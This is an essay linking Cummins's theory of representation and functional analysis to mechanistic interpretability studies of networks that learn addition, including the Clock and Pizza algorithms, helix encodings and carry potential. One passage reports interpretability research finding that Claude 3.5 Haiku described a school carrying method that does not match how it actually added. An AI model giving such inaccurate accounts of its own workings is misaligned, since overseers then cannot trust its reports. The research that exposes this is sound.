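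Imagine that archaeologists dig up a device and learn from old documents that it is an adding machine. They can run it by turning a handle, but they don't know how to enter a number or read a result. Then they find an interpretation under which the device's changes of state are calculations of sums. In doing so, they also learn what the states represent, without a separate discovery about meaning.

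The interpretation adds nothing to the causal explanation. The wiring explains why "9" lights up after someone presses 2 and 2, and the interpretation explains why this counts as giving their sum. Cummins compares interpreting a system to looking at a pool table through "Newton glasses", which show only arrows whose lengths and directions represent the momentum of the balls. The wearer could then see the game as a system that conserves momentum and energy. A good interpretation of an adding machine likewise filters out everything that doesn't matter to addition.

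A state can therefore keep its physical character while its content changes. If an engineer uncrossed the wires, the same pattern of light, "5", would represent five instead of six. The display doesn't fit a received view that Egan describes in *How to think about mental content*, on which cognitive theories appeal to states that have their contents essentially, so that a state with a different content would be a different type of state.

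Cummins also has to explain why the eggs and sauce in the hollandaise recipe don't represent anything, since one could map them onto other things too. He answers that we call the objects of a computation representations when it is important to see the computation as instantiating something else, and nobody has any reason to see sauce-making that way. But whatever is important is important to someone, so this answer raises the suspicion that content depends on the observer.

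### Galileo's geometry of motion

Cummins calls the kind of representation found in adding machines s-representation, where the "s" stands for simulation. A state s-represents something through its role in a more or less successful simulation. He introduced the term partly to distinguish this notion from the content of beliefs. He thought the notion was already familiar from mathematical modelling, where a parabola represents the path of a projectile or an equation represents a set of data.

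His main example comes from Galileo, who used geometry to prove a result about motion. One body accelerates uniformly from rest for a time $t$ and reaches a velocity $v$. Another moves for the same time at a constant velocity of $v/2$. Galileo showed that they travel the same distance. *Mental Representation and Meaning* explains the diagram he used, which consists of a triangle and a rectangle of equal height. The height represents the time $t$. The base of the triangle represents the velocity $v$, and the base of the rectangle, which is half as long, represents $v/2$. The areas represent the distances:

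$$\text{triangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t, \qquad \text{rectangle} = \tfrac{v}{2}\,t.$$

The areas are equal, so the distances are too.

Nothing in the diagram looks like a moving body or its path. Lines stand for times and velocities, and areas stand for distances, so resemblance cannot explain what the diagram represents. According to Cummins, it represents motion because the laws of geometry constrain the lines and areas in the same way that the laws of motion constrain the times, velocities and distances. In the Tower Bridge picture, the upper span is the physical relation between the distances travelled by the steady body and the accelerating one, and the lower span is the geometric relation between the areas of the rectangle and the triangle.

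Galileo chose what each line and area stood for, but his choice alone could not make them represent those things. If he had chosen to have the areas represent the bodies' final velocities, the equal areas would have implied that both bodies finish at the same velocity, when one is moving twice as fast as the other. Likewise, nobody thinks that a linear equation represents the relation between time and distance in free fall just because someone meant it to. Cummins calls an interpretation proper if the symbols really do represent what it assigns to them, which depends on whether the simulation works.

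### Misrepresentation as imperfect simulation

S-representation depends on simulation, so it is judged by the same standards as a model. It is a matter of degree, because one model can fit the data better than another, and it is relative to what the model simulates. A linear model may fit one system better than a second, but there is no point in asking which of them it "really" represents. The choice of model also depends on its purpose, and researchers may prefer a linear model of a complicated society to a more accurate one because its mathematics is manageable.

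Failures are often hard to trace to any one part of a system. Cummins imagines a programmer who writes a bridge-playing program and points to a data structure that represents an opponent's hand. If the program plays hopelessly, he thinks the programmer should say only that the structure was *meant* to represent the hand. The label "K-clubs" may make the structure seem to represent the king of clubs, but the label means that to English speakers regardless of what the structure does in the program. The programmer might fix the program by changing either the data structure or the processes that use it. So whether a structure represents anything depends on more than the structure itself.

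For Cummins, what a symbol represents depends on the processes that use it, so one can't settle what it represents before looking at what they do with it. Error in a machine is therefore unlike a false statement about Paris, in which the word "Paris" first picks out a city and the rest of the sentence then says something untrue about it. The difference between misrepresenting something and failing to represent it is only one of degree. Cummins says that we could describe Galileo's geometry, which did not fit mechanics perfectly, in either way. We tend to say that it misrepresented mechanical reality because it did much better than its competitors and we know how to improve it.

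Suppose the scrambled adder develops a fault, so that 2 + 2 now produces "2", which stands for 5, while the other fifteen entries stay the same. Under the interpretation already found, it simulates addition slightly imperfectly and misrepresents the sum of 2 and 2. But it also perfectly simulates a function that is like addition except that it takes 2 and 2 to 5, and relative to that function it has made no mistake.

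Theories on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it face a similar difficulty. If both shrews and mice cause the same state in someone, it seems that the state correctly represents "mouse or shrew", and the person never mistakes a shrew for a mouse. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Cummins thinks his theory escapes it because he can accept both descriptions of the faulty adder. A perfect simulation of the peculiar function is still an imperfect simulation of addition, and it is the simulation of addition that explains why the machine is useful for sums.

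The reply works for the adder, but it makes error depend on which function one compares the machine with. People who want sums will choose addition. For a system that nobody built for a purpose, the theory gives much less reason to call an outcome a mistake rather than a success at something else. Cummins's 1996 book treats error differently.

### Covariance, history and functional role

Cummins had further reasons for rejecting the rival theories of content. *Covariance II* argues that a computational theory can't explain representation by covariance without circularity. On such a theory, a system's states reliably covary with distant things only because the system already represents a good deal about the world. The paper also rejects theories based on evolutionary or learning history, on the grounds that an exact physical duplicate of a thinker would have the same cognitive capacities,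 and so the same representations, without sharing any of that history.

Functional-role semantics is much closer to Cummins's theory. On one version, a state represents cats because of its role in reasoning, which consists of the thoughts that lead to it and the thoughts that follow from it. Cummins grants that this theory and his own are ontologically equivalent, meaning they require the same things of the world. If a system realises the whole pattern of roles, it also simulates that pattern, and the interpretation maps the state in the cat role to cats. Conversely, any system that simulates the pattern has states that play those roles.

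Cummins thinks that interpretational semantics and functional-role theories differ in what they explain. A functional-role theorist typically starts with a human being, who obviously has thoughts, and concludes that a thought must get its content from its place in whatever structure the brain turns out to have. That may identify the right structure, but it does not explain why having a place in it gives a thought meaning. Cummins recalls that students often object that the theory is circular because it defines meaning in terms of thinking. Philosophers usually reply that one can define all the states together by their causal relations to one another and to inputs and outputs, without mentioning thought. Cummins accepts that such a definition is possible but believes the students have a point, because the definition picks out the state that represents cats without explaining why it represents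 them.

Interpretational semantics starts instead with a function that a system might simulate. If cats are among the arguments or values of that function, a state represents cats when its role in the simulation is to track them. The function need not have anything to do with thought, so a calculator represents numbers in the same sense as a mind does. Cummins describes the bare functional-role approach as interpretational semantics "with about half the story missing". He admits that this bare version is a straw man, because defenders of the approach always have in mind some function that the causal structure is supposed to realise, and nobody would choose a structure at random and declare that its parts had meanings.

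The difference matters for a challenge from the philosopher Stephen Stich. A computer's data structures have their effects because of their physical or formal properties, whatever they mean. Stich concluded that we can explain what the computer does without appealing to meaning. Cummins thinks Stich is right if the purpose of representation is to help explain what causes behaviour, as functionalists encourage people to believe. But Cummins thinks its purpose is to show that a mechanical process is also addition, or reasoning.

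The two theories agree about which states represent what, so no experiment on a system could decide between them. But Cummins's version makes it clear that anyone who interprets a system has to supply a function to map its states onto.

### The specification problem

The upper span of the bridge has to be stated independently of the machine. Mathematicians can define addition, multiplication and square roots without mentioning any device, and one can then look for a computation and an interpretation that would support the span. According to the CTC, thinking should work the same way. A cognitive capacity is a function that takes some propositions as premises and gives others as conclusions, and a system has the capacity if its state changes, under an interpretation, amount to drawing warranted conclusions.

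The Tower Bridge picture suits a subject that has laws of its own. An automated version of Galileo's geometry would derive some propositions about moving bodies from others, and the laws of mechanics would determine which ones ought to follow. But people also think intelligently about subjects without such laws, and Cummins's examples include recognising faces, finding the way home and dealing with clothes. Clothes obey the laws of physics, chemistry and economics, but there are no laws about clothing as such, in the way that there are laws about heat and temperature. There are rules about what to wear to different occasions and what needs ironing, but Cummins doubted that anyone could turn them into a program with a human grasp of the subject. He considered Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's suggestion that experts in such areas rely on examples instead of rules. If they are right, there may be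 no function to put on the bridge's upper span. *Interpretational Semantics* concedes that the Tower Bridge "can't be the whole story" about cognition.

Researchers would then have to define cognition by example, as whatever people do when they solve problems or find their way home. A machine would count as intelligent if nobody could tell its performance from a person's, as Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. Cummins thought this would leave the CTC without a method. Engineers who can state a function can analyse it into steps and build a machine that carries them out. Without such a statement, they would have to proceed by slow trial and error, as nature does.

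The training of neural networks has since made trial and error fast, so people can now build systems that recognise faces or give advice about clothes despite the specification problem. The problem still makes those systems hard to interpret. Examples can replace part of the missing specification: a researcher can use photographs of faces paired with the right names to establish what a network's inputs and outputs represent. But the examples don't supply the steps in between, and the carry state in column addition got its content from such a step. To say what a state halfway through the network represents, the researcher also needs an analysis of how one gets from a face to a name.

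## A worked case: networks that add

Addition is already well specified, so anyone who studies a network that adds knows the upper span of Cummins's bridge, the function from addends to sums, and can concentrate on the steps by which the network computes it.

In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so that the numbers wrap round after 112 as the hours do after 12. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17.

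The network reads two numbers and an equals sign and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Its answer is the one with the highest score. An attention layer brings information about the two numbers together at the equals sign, and a layer of 512 neurons then processes the combined information. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing about the symbol for 50 indicates that it comes after 49.

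There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement known as grokking. Memorising the training sums could not have produced this, so the network must have learned a method that also worked for sums outside the training set.

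### The trigonometric method

In effect, the network places the numbers on several dials, each with 113 equally spaced positions. Each dial has its own frequency $k$, which is how many positions apart consecutive numbers sit. On the dial with frequency 14, the number 0 is at the top, 1 is 14 positions further round, and so on. The number $a$ therefore sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

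On any one dial, call the angle of the first number $\alpha$ and the angle of the second $\beta$. The network starts with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them to get the cosine of the angle of the sum,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

and uses a similar identity for the sine. It then compares the result with the angle of every candidate answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and adds up these values across the five frequencies to get the score for $c$.

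When $a = 50$ and $b = 80$, the angles at frequency 14 are 70.1° for 50 and 328.1° for 80. They add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is the angle for 17. In sines and cosines, the calculation is 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°.

For the candidate $c = 17$, $a + b - c$ is 113, so

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k \times 113}{113}\right) = \cos(2\pi k) = 1$$

for every frequency, because $k$ is a whole number of turns. For $c = 18$ the difference is 112, one step short of a full set of turns, and the value is $\cos(2\pi k/113)$, which is less than 1. The table gives the scores for 17, 18 and 25, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

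| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

A network with only frequency 14 would distinguish 17 from 25 poorly, because the two numbers are eight apart and eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost exactly one turn of the dial. The other frequencies separate them easily.

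These five frequencies are not special. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies simpler two-layer networks, finds that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its phases were aligned.

### The evidence for it

Nanda and colleagues began with signs of periodicity. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six appeared with any strength in the numbers the network uses to encode its inputs, and attention and the neurons also responded periodically. This evidence is only suggestive, and later parts of the network made little use of one of the six frequencies.

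The weights provided better evidence. The connections from the neurons to the output scores can be described almost exactly by ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activity along each direction matched the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, with between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance explained. The formula for the final scores explained 95% of their variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

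The researchers then intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability. Replacing the activity of those 433 neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

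The interventions are the strongest evidence, because the network worked better without the parts that the analysis leaves out. They show with less certainty how attention and the neurons carry out the multiplication in the middle of the method, and later researchers have disputed that step.

Nanda and colleagues also used their analysis to track the network during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric mechanism grew while the loss on both the training sums and the test sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost what it had memorised. So for thousands of passes the network gave the same correct answers to the training sums while changing how it produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes work on grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking a mechanism.

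### The network as an adding machine

In Cummins's terms, the capacity is addition modulo 113. The analysing capacities are placing numbers on a dial, combining two positions, comparing the result with each candidate's position, and adding up the comparisons. Their organisation is the order of these steps. The first three run in parallel for the five frequencies, and the last combines the results.

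The interpretation $I$ maps the input symbols to the numbers being added and the highest-scoring output to their sum. It also covers intermediate states, such as activity along one pair of directions in the neuron layer, which represents the position of $a+b$ on the dial with frequency 14. Like the carry state in column addition, this activity gets its content from its role in the calculation. A network that looked up each sum in a memorised table would not need a state with that content.

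As with the adding machine whose buttons had no labels, more than one interpretation of the symbols works. Suppose we doubled the number assigned to every symbol, again keeping the remainder after division by 113. The symbols for 50, 80 and 17 would then stand for 100, 47 and 34, and 100 + 47 leaves 34 after division by 113. The network would still add perfectly, but its frequency 14 would become frequency 7. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 would also work. The frequencies that researchers report therefore depend on the usual choice of which number each symbol stands for.

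### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' method became known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different method. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed, so that it could add the two numbers' encodings but not multiply them. Both networks learned to place the numbers around circles.

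In the method they called the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. With $w_k$ now equal to $2\pi k/59$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The part in the large brackets on the right depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can find the answer by determining which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. The factor in front may be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. The network can correct for this by taking an absolute value, which its neurons can do easily.

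The two methods assign different scores to a candidate $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Both methods produce scores that favour the right answer, but the Pizza's scores shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the Pizza method cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. This effect is incidental in Cummins's sense, so it is a clue to how a network adds.

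Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness with a measure that is low when the score of the right answer depends heavily on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also tested each network using only some of its circles. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. With three, it got 91.4% right, because pairs opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. The ordinary-attention network got every sum right with three circles. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

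In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these two algorithms are versions of a single one, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one replace a problem modulo 91 with two smaller problems, modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 satisfies both conditions.

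This is impossible for 113, which is prime, but each frequency does something similar. In the worked sum, frequency 14 gives nearly the same score to 9, 17 and 25, which are eight apart. Another frequency gives high scores to a different set of candidates, and only 17 scores well at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

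Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise in practice. In that description, attention produces the angle of the sum before the signal reaches the neurons, so the inputs to the neurons should form a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make.

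The newly trained networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' measure, which is even more Clock-like than the original Clock network. The paper also shows that a good fit is weak evidence for either method, because formulas designed for one can explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other. But a high score on the measure doesn't establish that a network uses the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when a network receives the two encodings side by side instead of added together, its neurons' activity hardly depends on the difference between the numbers, even though their inputs do not form the Clock's circle.

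The evidence now favours the view that these networks use a single family of methods rather than two unrelated ones. Broadly, one functional analysis fits them all. They place numbers on circles, combine the positions and compare the result with each candidate answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds much the same in an image-generating network that learned addition from pictures of the numbers. The dispute is over how a network combines the positions, which affects what some intermediate states represent. The inputs to the neurons might stand for the position of the sum or for a midpoint, and both interpretations fit the network's inputs and outputs equally well.

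### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three of them on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the sums right, while GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got about 80%.

All three models appeared to represent a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line reflects the size of $a$, and the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so the position gives the last digit.

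To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by as much as 7.21. Inserting the complete original state raised it by up to 8.34, while a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

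Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for $a+b$ out of the helices for $a$ and $b$, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the trigonometric calculation that would produce the new helix, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it either. They therefore have good evidence about the states before and after the calculation, but the calculation itself remains a hypothesis. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

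*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method of addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel. One works with approximate values and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits. One of its features acts like an entry in a memorised table, mapping a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

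The researchers found the same table feature in texts that contain no explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, for example, the feature helped predict the publication year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the calculation again adds 36 and 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This supports the label they gave the feature, since 9 and 9 add up to a number ending in 8.

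Interventions like this matter because the researchers trace paths in a more interpretable substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the model's answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths as before. The model had given a correct functional analysis of the capacity to add 36 and 59, the one taught in schools, but that analysis does not describe how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that did not have to match those explanations. Explaining addition and performing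 it are therefore two capacities, and each needs its own analysis.

The two-path account and the helix account may partly describe the same thing. The circle that repeats every 10 carries the information that the last-digit path needs, and the straight line carries the approximate size. The accounts differ over whether a model adding 6 and 9 gets the last digit, 5, by looking up a stored result or by rotating around the circle. The researchers studied different models, so each account could also be right about the models it describes.

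### A carry that is not a whole number

Longer sums require carrying, and language models usually write the leading digits first, before the digits that the carry comes from. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an openly available model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model tracks a continuous quantity, the carry potential, instead of a whole-number carry.

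Their example is 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, these contribute 1.4 and 0.11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.51. Rounding down gives the ordinary carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes it 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

Rounding the exact carry potential down always gives the right carry, so on this account a perfect model would give the same answers as column addition. A model that estimates the potential with some error should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster around whole numbers and were rare near the halfway points, and a curve based on random errors in the estimate accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. Wen and colleagues also moved the model's internal states in the direction they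 took to represent a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit the model produced, and a smaller push was enough when the state was already near a boundary.

The researchers have not found the circuit that computes the potential, so their analysis is less complete than that of the small transformer. Still, the pattern of errors is a reason to interpret the state as 1.51 rather than 1, even though both values give the same digit.

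Once the symbols have their ordinary labels, a complete record of a network's inputs and outputs shows whether it adds, which fixes the upper span of Cummins's bridge. But a memorised table, the Clock and the Pizza could all produce the same record. Qwen3-4B's mistakes provided a clue to its method. If a network always answers correctly, researchers have to examine its scores and internal states to find out how it adds, or interfere with it until it makes mistakes.

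## Is mechanistic interpretability functional analysis?

The accounts of adding networks explain a capacity by simpler capacities, as Cummins said such explanations should. But the researchers who produce them say they are looking for mechanisms, and philosophers of science have a separate theory of mechanistic explanation. Many accounts of circuits would satisfy both theories, but a functional analysis may attribute all the simpler capacities to the whole system, whereas a mechanistic explanation must identify the part that has each capacity.

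### Circuits as mechanisms

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* defines mechanistic explanation in the usual way, as identifying the parts of a mechanism, what each part is like and can do, how the parts affect one another, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon being explained. The location of the parts usually matters a great deal. For example, a heart can't beat unless its ventricles and valves are in the right places.

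In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a phenomenon into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each to a part that might carry it out (localisation), and then try to put the system back together. Kästner and Crook contrast this with methods that explain one decision at a time, such as highlighting the region of an image that most affected its classification.

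Their example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which explains the mistake and lets people predict similar ones. This is a good case for looking inside networks, but it doesn't favour mechanisms over functional analysis. The explanation attributes a capacity to some neurons and shows how it contributes to classification, and Cummins would call that capacity the neurons' function.

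Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, fits networks more closely to the philosophers' definition, which divides a mechanism into entities and activities. The entities include neurons, connections and circuits, and the activities are the operations they perform. In a footnote, Rabiza concedes that it may be unclear how network structures qualify as entities, and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components in the hardware. That assumption is doubtful, because no lasting piece of hardware corresponds to a neuron. A processor that calculates one neuron's activation goes on to calculate many others, and a second copy of the model runs on different chips. Only the neuron's place in the calculation stays the same, so any parts the network has are parts of a calculation rather than of a machine.

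*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also treats the field as a search for mechanisms, but at many levels, as biologists study organs, cells and molecules. It questions the common assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Changing the autoencoder's settings changes how many features it finds in the same network and how fine-grained they are. Researchers tend to see this as a failure to find the real features, but the paper suggests that different decompositions might suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

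The strictest version comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network alone and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really in the network and not to convenient idealisations.
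- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also define how faithful an explanation is. Suppose an explanation $E$ implies that layer $i$ of a network will have activations $\mathbf{s}_i$, and its actual activations are $\mathbf{x}_i$. Then $E$ is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that $\mathbf{s}_i$ closely matches $\mathbf{x}_i$ at every layer. An explanation can therefore match the network's outputs without being faithful. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added two numbers by describing the school method of carrying the 1. That method produces the right outputs, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it does not match the model's internal steps.

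Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations by purpose, such as the heart's purpose of pumping. This contrast doesn't exclude Cummins's functional analysis, because he had separated functions from purposes. But their definition of faithfulness is stricter than his requirements, because the stages of an explanation must match the network's layers. For example, "The network places numbers on circles, combines the positions and compares the result with each candidate" may be a true analysis, but it implies nothing about the activations at a given layer without a mapping from steps to states.

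### Functional analysis as an unfinished mechanism

In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that we don't have to choose between functional analysis and mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short announcement of their argument, Piccinini calls functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations". A mechanism sketch is a model with gaps, which its author covers with words such as "process" or "control". For example, a psychologist might explain face recognition with a diagram in which one box stores the faces a person has seen. A neuroscientist could fill in that box by finding the brain area that stores them.

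Piccinini and Craver's main reason is that a real step in a performance must differ from an arbitrary slice of it. They hold that a simpler capacity is a real step only if specific components, or specific configurations of components, have it. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three claims in their position: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. The last claim matters most here because, if it is true, analyzing a network's capacity explains little until researchers have found the components that have the simpler capacities.

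*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver make a claim about what functional analyses are, but defend it by saying how psychologists ought to support them. It also points out that their argument can't cover analyses that divide a task into sub-tasks, such as the steps of a recipe, because these attribute the sub-capacities to the whole cook. It proposes that the author's intention to refer to underlying structures makes a box diagram a sketch, even if every label is functional. By that test, interpretability researchers draw sketches, since someone who labels a box "combine the positions" usually hopes to find where the network does it. But the researchers' intentions don't settle whether the diagram already explains anything.

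Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that a functional analysis can explain a capacity without identifying the components that realize it. Craver had objected that boxes and arrows without real components either redescribe the phenomenon or say only how it might work. Weiskopf replies that evidence separates an actual explanation from a possible one, and that we can have evidence for a capacity without knowing where it is located. For example, if someone explains a child's ability to divide by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, a teacher can test each of these separately. Cummins had already required in 1983 that there be grounds for attributing the simpler capacities apart from the analysis that uses them.

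An experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969 shows how much this kind of evidence can establish. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses it at length. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, and pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been on the list. They took equally long whether or not the number had been there. If they had stopped searching when they found a match, they should have answered faster when there was one, because a list of six numbers would then take 3.5 comparisons on average instead of six. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering. This explains the equal times without mentioning any part of the brain.

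Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right that a full explanation of one particular response has to include everything that made a difference to it, including the objects involved. But Rumana thinks they are wrong about questions that ask why one thing happened rather than another, as Sternberg's did. Interpretability researchers ask both kinds of question. For example, on the second kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 1995 rather than 1998 for the journal citation because it was using the sum of 6 and 9, not the sum of 9 and 9. Understanding this answer doesn't require knowing where the feature for that sum is located, although the researchers needed its location to do the experiment that supports the answer.

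Weiskopf goes further and defends models with parts that nobody thinks are real. One model of how people recognise objects makes distant cells fire together by connecting them with infinitely fast links. The brain has no such links, but they stand in for whatever synchronises its distant regions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition would rule this model out. Their stricter standard seems reasonable for neural networks. Psychologists tolerate such fictions partly because they can't see what the brain does instead, whereas an interpretability researcher can inspect and change any state in the network.

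Defenders of functional analysis still accept limits on what counts as a good explanation. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) holds that psychological explanations can capture real causal structure without being mechanistic in the narrow sense. The remaining disagreement is about whether a step can be real without a distinct part that carries it out.

### Capacities that share their parts

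Neural networks are a hard test of that requirement, because one neuron may contribute to many features and one feature may be spread over many neurons. Many researchers think networks store features in superposition, as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A layer can then hold more features than it has neurons.

A very small example shows the principle, although its directions are much further from right angles than those in a large network. Imagine a layer with two neurons and three features, each with its own direction:

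$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only the second feature is present, the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87. To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies these values by the feature's two numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The test gives 1 for $f_2$ and 0 for the others. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are present together, the values become 0.5 and 0.87. The tests for $f_1$ and $f_2$ then give only 0.5 each, and the test for $f_3$ still gives 0. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together.

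This layer has the capacity to register each of three features, but it has no separate part for any of them. The first neuron is involved in all three, so damaging it would disturb all three, and a researcher who removed neurons one at a time would not find separate neurons for each feature. But the analysis into three capacities is correct, and it predicts the effect of adding $f_2$ to the layer's state.

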